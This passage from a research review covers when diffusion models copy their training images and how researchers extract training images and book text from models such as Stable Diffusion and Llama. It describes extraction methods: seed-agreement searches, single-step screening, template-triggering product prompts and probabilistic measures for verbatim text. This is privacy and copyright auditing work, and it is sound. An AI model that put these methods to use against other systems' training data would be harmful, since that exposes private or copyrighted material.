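Training measures the error only on 0 and 10, so it favours the ideal denoiser, even though that denoiser has about ten times the error on the new number.

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the correct denoiser for a population does not minimise the training error on a finite sample from it. The denoiser that does minimise it copies the training examples. When the data fall into well-separated clusters, the gap in training error between the two denoisers is largest at low noise, and even very large training sets do not remove it. The paper also proves that a network needs more and more weights to represent the copying denoiser as the training set grows,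 whereas a compact network can represent the correct one.

### Too many images for the network

In 2023, many researchers thought diffusion models generalised because they lacked the capacity to memorise. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained a standard model on the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10 and checked 10,000 generated pictures. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They found no copies at any point in training. This test can miss a copy of an image that appears twice in the training set, because the two nearest images are then equally close.

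Researchers who suspected that 50,000 images were too many for a network to copy tried smaller training sets and trained for ten times as long as usual. With 1,000 images, more than 90% of the outputs were copies, but with 5,000 the network still failed to copy many of the training images. To compare networks, they estimated the largest training set on which at least 90% of a network's outputs were copies. Widening the network raised this size from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Deepening it raised the size at first and then lowered it.

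Another of their results is hard to explain by capacity. When they gave the training images random labels, more than 65% of the outputs from models trained on all 50,000 images were copies. The labels carried no information about the pictures, so this kind of network evidently has the capacity to copy from a training set that large.

### Copying takes longer with more images

Gu's team had also noticed that copying increased with longer training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when it began. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of celebrities and used the same one-third test for copies. In a network with 4 million weights, picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps for every photograph in the set.

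The memorisation time, the number of training steps after which a model begins to output copies, was about 300,000 for 1,000 photographs and would be about 3 million for 10,000, or about 300 steps per photograph. After its pictures become good and before it starts copying, the network produces new faces. At the same ratio, a network trained on fewer than about 330 photographs would start copying before its pictures were good.

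Doubling a network's width halved both the time it took to produce good pictures and the time it took to start copying, so the number of photographs needed to separate the two times hardly changed. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that capacity still matters, because above some dataset size, which depends on the network, the network can't represent the ideal denoiser and won't copy however long it trains.

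Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportionality in much larger networks. They trained models with about 500 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After 262,144 steps, between 1% and 100% of the outputs were copies by the one-third test, with the lowest rate for the largest set. The model trained on 16,384 images made its best pictures at about the time copying was expected to begin, and none of them were copies. It had about 30,000 weights per training image, and each image consists of only 3,072 numbers, so a shortage of weights can't explain why it was not yet copying.

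Favero's team repeated Kadkhodaie's experiment with pairs of networks, but compared their outputs throughout training. They trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from both, starting from the same noise. Until the memorisation time, the two models produced nearly identical faces, though some lacked overall coherence. After that, the faces diverged, and each model's moved closer to its own training photographs. Two networks can therefore produce nearly identical faces without the 100,000 photographs each that Kadkhodaie's team needed, if training stops early enough.

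This weakens the argument for stored examples based on the ideal denoiser. Training leads towards that denoiser, but a model whose training stops well before its memorisation time is still far from it. The patch theory is still viable, because two networks trained on different faces could build the same picture from fragments common to both sets.

The proportionality also held when Favero's team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned web images and when they trained a text diffusion model on Wikipedia passages.

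### Why general features come first

The reason for the delay is easiest to see in a simplified network whose kernel (its measure of similarity between inputs) stays fixed during training. Such a network corrects many independent patterns of error, each at its own rate $\lambda$, and after $\tau$ steps a share $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ of the error in that pattern remains. Patterns that many training images support have high rates. In Favero and colleagues' analysis, the rates for features of the whole population do not depend on the number of training images, $n$. A pattern that pulls the estimate towards one particular image gets its support from that image alone, which makes up only $1/n$ of the training set. Its rate is roughly

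$$\lambda_{\text{image}} \approx C\,\frac{\sigma^{\nu}}{n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $C$ and $\nu$ depend on the kernel. The time needed to learn the pattern is about $1/\lambda$, so it grows in proportion to $n$ and is longest at low noise.

Suppose each training step removes 1/1,000 of the remaining error in a general feature and $1/(100n)$ of the remaining error in an image-specific pattern, where $n$ is the number of training images. After 5,000 steps, less than 1% of the error in the general feature remains. With 1,000 training images, 95% of the image-specific error remains, and with 10,000 images, 99.5% does.

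In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) traced the slow patterns to the way diffusion training shows the network each image many times with different noise. They calculated the learning rates of all the patterns and found a fast group, which carries features of the whole population, and a slow group, which is tied to the noise around individual images. The slow group would not exist if the network saw each image with only one sample of noise. Adding a penalty that acted only on the slow group suppressed copying in ordinary U-Nets, which is good evidence that the slow patterns cause the copying.

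These rates depend on the same gradient comparisons as Domingos's path kernel. By his theorem, every output is a sum over the training examples, even before the memorisation time. But two networks trained on different faces can reach nearly the same sum, so the theorem does not show that an output depends on which examples a network saw.

### When copying comes before the rule

A network can also begin to copy before it has learned anything general enough to be useful. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) studied this in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, using pictures of 36 black or white pixels divided into groups, each of which had to contain an even number of black pixels. With groups of three, about 17 million pictures obey the rule, and a typical training set contained 4,096 of them. Larger groups make the rule harder to learn, because seeing only some of a group's pixels gives no clue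 about whether the group obeys it.

Their diffusion models learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. The memorisation time, defined as the point where 10% of the outputs exactly matched training pictures, hardly depended on the rule. It grew as $n^{1.14}$, slightly faster than the training set size $n$. With groups of six and 1,024 or 2,048 training pictures, copying began first and the model did not learn the rule. With 4,096 or more, the model learned the rule before it started copying. No network learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps, and if more pictures obeyed it than expected by chance, the extra ones were copies.

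Favero's team found the same pattern with strings generated by a simple grammar. A model trained on 256 strings produced grammatical strings only by copying, while one trained on 16,384 learned the grammar first. Whether a model learns an abstraction therefore depends on how many training examples it has relative to the abstraction's difficulty. A model can appear to have learned a rule when it hasn't, because the examples it copies all obey the rule.

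Wang and colleagues also report that new pictures were mostly new combinations of twelve-pixel groups that had appeared in training. This is weak evidence for exemplars, because there are only 2,048 valid groups and a training set of 4,096 pictures contains nearly all of them. The model had almost no opportunity to produce a valid group it had not seen.

Their results on individual pictures support the mixed view. The models started to follow the rule abruptly, at about the same step for every starting noise, but copying spread gradually. Late in training, a model copied from some starting noises and generalised from others, and the same noise could lead to a copy at one step and a new valid picture at a later one.

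### Novelty, fidelity and the choice of clock

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, think it is largely settled why large diffusion models do not memorise. They argue that the time a model needs to memorise grows with the dataset until it exceeds any reasonable training budget, and that researchers should now study what models learn before they start to copy.

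Generalisation can be divided into novelty, the absence of copies, and fidelity, which is how closely the generated pictures match the distribution of real ones. A model needs both, since random noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity, and a model that only copies can still have high fidelity. The usual measures of picture quality compare generated pictures with a collection of real ones, so copies score well and the scores don't show when copying begins.

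Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They took memorisation to begin when the error on unseen images diverged from the error on training images. Larger training sets delayed copying and improved fidelity. Larger networks copied sooner but reached better fidelity before copying began. A simple ratio of weights to images can't predict both results, because adding weights and removing images both raise the ratio but have opposite effects on fidelity.

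Marion and Wu had expected fidelity to improve until copying began and then to get worse. Instead, the distance between the generated and real pictures fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. It appeared whether they measured the distance to training images or to unseen ones, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. They looked for a cause in the errors at different noise levels and found none. Similar experiments on ImageNet did not show the pattern, although the two researchers point to a similar one in Bonnaire's results on faces. Where the pattern occurs, stopping training when quality first begins to fall could be too early.

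Researchers also disagree about whether to measure memorisation time in training steps or in the number of times the network sees each image. Favero and Bonnaire's teams count steps. When both teams used the whole training set at every step, so that the network saw each image equally often whatever the size of the set, larger sets still took longer to memorise. Favero's team also found that the number of steps was essentially the same for small and large batches (the groups of images used in each step). But Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorisation, which suggests that the number of times the network sees each image matters. They varied the batch only from 16 to 128 images and used a different optimiser from Bonnaire's main experiments, so the results may not apply to the same conditions. If a developer wants to stop training before memorisation,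 the two measures give different stopping points whenever the batch size changes.

### Different networks, same images

The network's design also affects copying. When Levine and Weiss added a fourth pooling layer to a U-Net trained on 1,000 photographs of faces, it went from generating new faces to mostly copying the training photographs. The size of the area of the image that influences each output pixel can't be the only thing that matters, because two other changes had effects without altering it. Reducing the number of channels, the separate features the network computes at each position, made the faces blurry, and changing how the network treats the image's borders removed its information about position.

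A network without convolutions copied its training set exactly when its hidden layer had 1,000 units, the same as the number of training photographs. Versions with 500 or 100 units produced new faces with less detail. A polynomial denoiser of degree 27 produced near-copies from some starting noises and new faces from others.

Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its design suits the data. However, they trained every network for 500 passes through the photographs and compared the results at the end. The fourth pooling layer might make copying possible, or only make it start sooner. Repeating the comparison at many points during training would show which, and connect the explanation based on design with the one based on training time.

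### Dependence that copy detectors miss

Copy tests detect outputs that nearly match one training image, but a model can rely on its training images before it produces any. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 greyscale faces and compared the outputs they generated from the same noise. Averaged over 15 networks, the outputs were most alike early in training, then grew apart while the error on unseen faces was still falling.

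By the time that error reached its minimum, the point where developers often stop training, the networks were generating clearly different faces, and some had features that closely resembled those of the nearest training photograph. The one-third test flagged fewer than one picture in a thousand on average throughout the runs.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn. Networks first learn coarse structure, which is the same for any sample of faces. They then learn finer detail, which depends more on the training photographs but still helps with new faces. A model can therefore generalise better while depending more on its particular training set. They warn that stopping training when error on unseen images is lowest may not be enough to protect privacy. Favero's team saw their pair of models diverge only when copying began. Averaging over more networks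 may have revealed an earlier, smaller divergence.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, use the term structural memorisation for any systematic difference in how a model treats training images and unseen ones, whether or not it copies. They measure the difference at each noise level as

$$G(\sigma) = \frac{L_{\text{unseen}}(\sigma) - L_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}{L_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}$$

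where $L$ is the average squared error when the model removes noise of level $\sigma$. If the error is 1.2 on unseen images and 1.0 on training images, $G$ is 20%. In models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, $G$ grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. It was largest at intermediate noise. Under heavy noise, a model can do little better than guess an average, and under light noise the picture is still visible, so having seen the image before helps most in between.

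Kaiser and Kollmann also examined unfinished pictures during generation. At each stage, they compared the model's estimate of the final picture with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar unseen images of the same class. The estimates were more similar to the training images, and this difference increased with training and network size. Similarity to the unseen images did not fall, so the pictures were not getting worse. The results are averages over many pictures, and Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how they relate to copying or to leaks of private data. But they show that a model can depend considerably on its training set even when its copy rate is zero.

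The difference also grew when they divided CIFAR-10 into more classes and told the model which class each image belonged to. A narrower class contains fewer images, so the model has fewer examples to generalise from. This may be why random labels caused so much copying in Gu's experiment. Kaiser and Kollmann expect written prompts to be an extreme case.

Image models may copy typical images before the unusual ones that the mixed view would pick out. Feldman's argument and the associative memory both suggest that a model should keep unusual items whole. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules were more common than others. Although every string was unique, the models first made exact copies of strings built from common parts. Datasets with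 more rare items took longer to memorise.

Before any full copies appeared, the models produced common parts too often, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call partial memorisation. To measure it, they subtract the matches that a fair sampler would produce by chance. If 30% of a fair sampler's parts would appear in the training set and 44% of the model's do, the measure is (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.2. They found the same preference for common parts in diffusion models trained on images. Other researchers have reported that rare texts are over-represented among those that language models memorise, so distinctiveness may affect memorisation differently there. In diffusion models, a copy of a very typical training item could easily be mistaken for a learned prototype.

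### From thousands of images to a billion

Most experiments that follow a model from generalising to copying use a few thousand small images, because copying then begins soon enough to observe. Marion and Wu found it difficult to set up an experiment in which a model first made reasonably good pictures and later copied, all within a practical amount of training. At Bonnaire's 300 steps per image, a commercial generator trained on a billion images would begin to copy only after 300 billion steps. Other networks and optimisers need different numbers of steps, and nobody has checked whether the number stays proportional to the size of the training set from a few thousand images up to a billion.

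Capacity should also matter more at that scale. A network with 2 billion weights trained on a billion images has two weights per image, compared with 30,000 in Favero's largest experiment, so it could not store all of its training images however long it trained. If the small experiments are a guide, a commercial model should be well within the stage of training when most outputs are new. But Kaiser and Kollmann's results suggest that its outputs could still be biased towards its training images, especially when a prompt describes something that few of them show.

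Marion and Wu's claim convincingly explains why copying is rare, but not why commercial models occasionally copy particular images long before the predicted memorisation time. Favero's analysis suggests that repeated images may be one reason, since the rate at which a network learns an image-specific pattern depends on that image's share of the training set. A model should therefore begin to copy an image that appears a thousand times after about a thousandth as many steps as one that appears once.

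## Extracting training images from diffusion models

If a large generator learns to copy repeated images first, those images are the best place to look for copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known search of this kind. Other researchers usually cite it under the name of Nicholas Carlini, who organised the project. Its main target was Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator with 890 million weights, trained on captioned images from the web.

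### Why agreement between seeds reveals a copy

The number that determines the starting noise is called the seed. With an ordinary prompt such as "a lighthouse at dusk", different seeds produce different pictures, because many pictures fit the words. If many seeds produce almost the same picture, something other than the words must be fixing the details, most likely a training image. The team could therefore find suspected copies by comparing a model's outputs with one another.

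"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (Carlini et al., 2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in total. For each caption, the paper looked for a group of at least ten nearly identical pictures. At first, many unrelated pictures matched because they had grey backgrounds, so the paper divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged each pair of pictures by its worst-matching tiles.

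They then compared the suspicious pictures with the training images. Their measure of distance between two images $a$ and $b$, each a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, was

$$\ell_2(a, b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

A training image counts as extracted if an efficient procedure that does not receive the image can produce a picture within a chosen distance of it. The limit for Stable Diffusion was 0.15, whereas saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. A second definition, eidetic memorisation, also requires that at most $k$ training images lie that close to the output. If the training data hold 300 near-identical copies of a logo, the logo can be extractable, but it counts as eidetically memorised only if $k$ is at least 300. Memorisation at a small $k$ is therefore more worrying for privacy.

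Ninety-four images met the distance limit. The team also manually inspected the 1,000 most suspicious images and found near-copies that did not meet the limit. They reported 109 extracted images in all, although they put the number of additional copies at 13, which would make 107. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and many of the rest were products, logos or posters.

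*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reports that copies of training images are recognisable after a single denoising step, when other pictures are still blurred. Early estimates are usually averages of many possible pictures, so a sharp one means that the model can plausibly produce only one picture for that caption. Webster used this to screen captions by generating four single-step pictures for each, which took about 1/2,000 of the computation needed to generate 500 complete pictures.

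Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain mathematically why the seed stops mattering. Stable Diffusion estimates the clean picture twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $g$, often about 7. At the first step, the estimate without the prompt is close to the mean $\mu$ of the training data. Kim and colleagues prove that if the training error on a caption and its image $x^*$ is low enough, the estimate with the prompt is already close to $x^*$, almost whatever the noise. The combined estimate is then approximately

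$$\mu + g\,(x^* - \mu)$$

Suppose the training images are again the numbers 0 and 10, with a mean of 5, and the model has memorised a caption that belongs to 10. With $g = 7$, the first combined estimate is 5 + 7 × (10 − 5) = 40. This is far above 10, but it pushes every seed in the same direction. At later steps, the estimate without the prompt also moves towards 10, because its input has already shifted in that direction. If both estimates end at 10, so does the picture. The proof assumes that the network's estimates are the best possible, which real networks only approximate.

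### Where the search looked

The 109 are different training images, and each had to appear at least ten times among the 500 pictures generated for its caption to be counted. At least 2% of the outputs for those captions were therefore copies. Dividing 109 by the 175 million generated pictures gives about 0.6 per million, but that understates the rate of copying because it counts each training image only once. Few users would type those exact captions, so the results are weak evidence of how often copies appear in ordinary use.

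These results also don't set an upper limit on how much the model has memorised. The search excluded less duplicated images, and it would have missed any copy that appeared in fewer than ten of the 500 pictures. It also compared pixels at fixed positions, so a slightly shifted or cropped copy could fail the distance test.

The same method recovered 23 images from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights, using the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. Nasr and colleagues call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. However, the two rates are not directly comparable, because the Stable Diffusion test used 350,000 captions, including those of much less duplicated images, which should give fewer copies per caption.

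The team also looked for copies of images that appeared only once in the training data, which bears on the mixed view's claim about distinctiveness. Before the search, they measured how unusual each training image was by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours, using CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images, all of them unique in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. So a large model can copy an image it has seen in only one version. But there was no matching test on ordinary images that appear once, so we can't tell whether being unusual made the difference.

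With smaller models, the team could search for copies of every training image. They trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million pictures without prompts. A fixed distance limit failed because pictures of plain blue sky are close to one another even when none is a copy. So they divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. By this measure, a picture at 0.07 from one training image and more than 0.2 from nearly all the others counts as a copy, but a picture at 0.06 from many skies does not.

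They found copies of 1,280 different images, about 2.5% of the dataset. Gu and colleagues had found none among 10,000 pictures, but they used a different test and a far smaller sample. Two standard models trained on all of CIFAR-10 produced copies of only 232 and 301 different images per million pictures, so a sample of 10,000 might contain only a few.

Some images also seem easier to copy than others, regardless of the type of network. A GAN, an older kind of image generator whose generating network never receives the training images as input, copied 361 CIFAR-10 images. Of these, 244 were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models had copied, compared with about ten expected by chance.

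### Copied objects in ordinary sampling

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 under conditions closer to ordinary use. They picked 9,000 images at random from a subset of its training data and generated one picture from each caption. They counted content as replicated if an object in the foreground or background appeared identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as a crop. To find candidates, they used SSCD, a network trained to score how likely one image is to be a copy of another.

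About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 against some training image, and the team saw a significant amount of copying among them. This share is far larger than the one implied by the pixel-based search, mainly because reproducing a single object, such as a sofa, counts as copying. The 1.88% figure could be too low, because the team searched only 12 million of the more than 2 billion training images. It could also be too high for typical users, because the prompts were captions from the training data, which contain phrases tied to particular images. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about 20% of the time.

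None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was used as its prompt, so comparing each picture only with that image would have found no copies. The same team found no significant copying in 100,000 pictures from a model trained on ImageNet and prompted only with class names.

### Templates

Webster found a systematic form of this partial copying. When given captions from a flooring retailer, Stable Diffusion reproduced a photograph of a furnished room exactly except for the carpet, which varied from picture to picture. Template memorisation means reproducing a layout that many training images share while details like the carpet vary, whereas verbatim memorisation means copying a whole image almost exactly.

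The web holds huge numbers of images like these. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, traced many to print-on-demand shops, whose software pastes each customer's design onto the same stock photograph of a cushion, T-shirt or phone case. They needed no access to the training data. They collected 108 product phrases such as "Area Rug" from shopping sites, added words such as "Galaxy", "Floral" or "I Heart ML", and generated about 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Forty-three of the phrases produced at least one template, and the team identified 67 templates in total. The prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" produced a picture of a real fashion model whom they could identify by name.

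Templates fit neither pure theory. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, one for the room and one for the carpet. The room is always 8, and the carpets in the training data are 0, 5 and 10. A model that stored only examples would generate (8, 0), (8, 5) and (8, 10), while one that stored only the average would always generate (8, 5). A template model also generates (8, 3) and (8, 7), which have new carpets in the same room.

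The room never varies, so the linear denoiser estimates it as 8 whatever the noise. The carpet has a variance of about 17, so it can take many values. The average of a group of pictures thus contains an exact copy of whatever never changes within the group. One output can therefore generalise about carpets while copying the room from somebody's photograph.

A real generator also trains on many other rooms and carpets, so it must separate these pictures from the rest. Psychologists' clustering models, which give each group its own average, describe this better than a single prototype or a full list of examples. The template also fits Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that diffusion models overproduce common parts before they copy whole items, since the room is a common part and each carpet is a rare one.

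Yarkoni's team found some evidence that the changing details also come from stored pictures, as a defender of exemplars could argue. One generated person had a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. But when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a few photographs of mugs with different designs and asked for a tea cup, it drew cups from above, an angle that none of those photographs showed, against backgrounds that resembled theirs. The viewpoint must have come from what the model had learned before, and the background from the mug photographs.

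Templates are harder to measure than whole copies, because the part of the image that changes lowers the similarity score. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports an average SSCD score of 0.43 for known templates in Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 0.79 for verbatim copies. *Finding DoRI* (2025) examined the same model after an attempt to remove its templates. Scoring whole pictures classed 24% of outputs as copies, while scoring only the foreground classed 35% as copies.

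Verbatim and template copying may also have different triggers. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, measured how strongly each part of a prompt influences the picture. The end-of-prompt marker had an unusually strong influence in a prompt that triggered verbatim copying, but not in one that triggered template copying. However, the verbatim example came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the template example from Stable Diffusion 2, so differences between the models could explain part of the contrast.

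### Models trained on deduplicated data

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed near-duplicates before training. Webster tested it and two other generators with captions that had looked suspicious in the first version:

| Model | Deduplicated training data | Copies of the caption's own image | Copies of another training image | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
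| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Whole copies almost disappeared from the two models with deduplicated data (Webster reports in the text that Stable Diffusion 2 produced none), but roughly a third to a half of the templates remained. A filter that compares whole images keeps both a room with a red carpet and the same room with a blue one, so the shared room can still appear thousands of times in the training data. The models also differ in other ways, so a proper test of deduplication would have to hold everything else constant.

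Majhi and Bagchi (2026) showed in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that a test can easily miss templates. They generated 1,576 pictures from prompts that Stable Diffusion 2 was known to have memorised. Only 40 closely matched the image paired with their own caption, but 1,184 matched at least one image in the set of possible sources. One family of sources included 65 images of a single room with different floors. An audit that checked whether each prompt retrieved its own image found no memorisation.

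Majhi and Bagchi also rechecked Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 61 images from a public benchmark of memorised pictures. Even without memorisation, a generated picture tends to resemble its source more than random images because the caption describes the source, so ranking each source against random images wrongly identified 596 of 2,365 control images as memorised. When they instead compared each image with captions that the model had not memorised, they could confirm 36 of the 61 at an expected false-discovery rate of 5%. Looking for occasional copies instead of typical resemblance raised this to about 46. Only 39 of 1,826 generated pictures (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and these came from 5 images. Most of the others copied the layout.

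DeepFloyd IF also still produces templates. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56 of 144 images (39%) generated from known template prompts matched a template. This rate applies only to prompts that Webster had already selected because they triggered templates.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and later Midjourney versions

Much less evidence exists for newer generators. Yarkoni and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1 with the product phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All three showed some copying, but less than the older models. Midjourney's pictures usually differed from the source in small details. Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes did not reproduce a template but still drew a person in the pose from the original photograph.

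The weaker results could mean that newer models memorise less, perhaps because of better filtering, or that they respond to different phrases. To find out which, researchers would have to run a new search on each model, as Nasr's team did with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Yarkoni's team reported no results for SDXL, which was released in 2023, between Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5.

Most of the numbers therefore describe models from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026, Joo's team still used prompts that earlier researchers had collected in 2023 and 2024, 500 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for Stable Diffusion 2. Zhao's team and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* tested the same two models. These models still matter because people build on them. Majhi and Bagchi confirmed 30 of the 61 benchmark images in RealisticVision 5.1, a popular community model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They had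 confirmed 36 in version 1.4, including 29 of those 30.

Yarkoni's team also gave a rough indication of how often ordinary users might get a template. Their product phrases appeared in about 0.05% of 1.8 million prompts from Stable Diffusion users and 0.18% of 7.13 million from Midjourney users. They ran 35 of the shortest through their own pipeline, and 15 produced a template. If that proportion held for the rest, these phrases would trigger copying in fewer than one prompt in a thousand. The 35 were not a random sample, and other phrases may also trigger templates.

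### What an extracted image proves

When the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produces a near-identical copy of the evangelist's Wikipedia portrait, the model must have supplied the details, because three words cannot specify the pixels of a photograph. Simple images such as blue skies can match by chance, but chance cannot explain why two portraits share the same pose, lighting and background. A successful extraction therefore shows that the image can be retrieved from the model, which rules out any theory that the model keeps only general summaries of all its training data.

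Extracting these images does not show how the model represents the rest of its training data. Nasr and colleagues write that a failed attack might have refuted the idea that these models copy and interpolate, but that "because our attacks succeed, this question remains open". Even a failed attack would have been weak evidence, since a test for whole copies would miss a generator that assembled every picture from tiny patches of training images. The 109 extracted images are fewer than one in a million of the training images, and the search selected them for unusual repetition.

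The images a diffusion model copies are a poor sample of what it has learned, because the same model can copy some of its training data and generalise from the rest. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that when researchers duplicated part of CIFAR-10 before training, the model copied the duplicated images and generalised from the others.

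Images that nobody can extract may still affect a model individually, as Kaiser and Kollmann's error measurements suggested. Nasr's team tried to identify the images a CIFAR-10 model had trained on by measuring its errors when it removed noise from candidate images. They correctly identified 71% of the training images and wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones. Extraction had recovered about 2.5% of the dataset, so the models' behaviour depended on many more individual images than they would reproduce.

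## Extracting training text from language models

Researchers can check for copying more easily in language models than in image models. They can test whether two passages have the same tokens in the same order, whereas comparing two images requires a measure of distance. They can also calculate the probability that a language model would produce a particular passage without having to generate it.

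### Continuing a passage word for word

The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and checks whether it continues with the next 50, about 38 words. In the simplest version, the software always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), and the passage counts as extracted only if all 50 tokens match.

Chatbots usually pick tokens at random, so a passage can come out on some attempts and not on others. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculated how likely the exact continuation is. If the tokens are $z_1, \dots, z_{100}$, that probability is

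$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

One run of the network over the real text gives all 50 factors. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in $n$ attempts is then $1 - (1 - p)^n$.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would reproduce a 50-token passage with a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. At 0.1 per token, the probability is $10^{-50}$, too low to ever observe. Even 0.1 is high for ordinary text. The model that Khandelwal's team equipped with a list of stored contexts averaged about 0.06 per word on Wikipedia. To reproduce 50 tokens in a row, a model must be nearly certain of almost all of them, and general knowledge of English doesn't provide that certainty unless the text follows an obvious pattern.

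Greedy decoding misses some passages that a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's open-weight model Llama 1 13B. Greedy decoding produced a continuation that differed slightly from the book, so the test failed. But the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, so sampling would produce it about once in seven attempts. Adding the probabilities of two near-identical continuations raised the total to 35.8%.

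More than a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token passage by two tokens or fewer, which is too many to add up all their probabilities. The team's program instead finds the most probable ones and reports a minimum for the total. In OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable nearly word for word, compared with 1.42% for exact matches.

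### From scattered passages to diffusion models of text

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues carried out the first well-known extraction of training text from a language model, recovering hundreds of exact passages by querying it. Some of the passages contained rare or sensitive information. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT, even though its developers had trained it in ways meant to prevent this.

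*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the extraction test to a newer kind of language model. A diffusion language model starts with blanks instead of noise and can fill in several tokens at each step, in any order. Luo's team found that using more steps makes exact recovery more likely. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of two missing tokens right on its own, and a 90% chance of getting the second right once it has the first. It succeeds 25% of the time if it fills in both at once, and 45% of the time if it fills them in one at a time. Ordinary language models always write one token at a time, and in matched tests they leaked more personal information than diffusion models did.

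### Two hundred books and fourteen open models

Most early studies reported an average extraction rate over random passages, which is a poor guide to how much of any one work a model has memorised. If 0.6% of passages are extractable, a model might have memorised a few lines of every book or the whole of one book in 170.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half of the books at random and the other half by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested each book in 100-token windows starting every ten characters, about 27,000 for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a continuation as extracted if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average of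 about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3%, and it had memorised effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The table compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author is suing Meta. It uses stricter thresholds for coverage, so 43.3% means that this much of the book consists of passages that the model has at least an even chance of reproducing exactly.

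| Model | Harry Potter, probability at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

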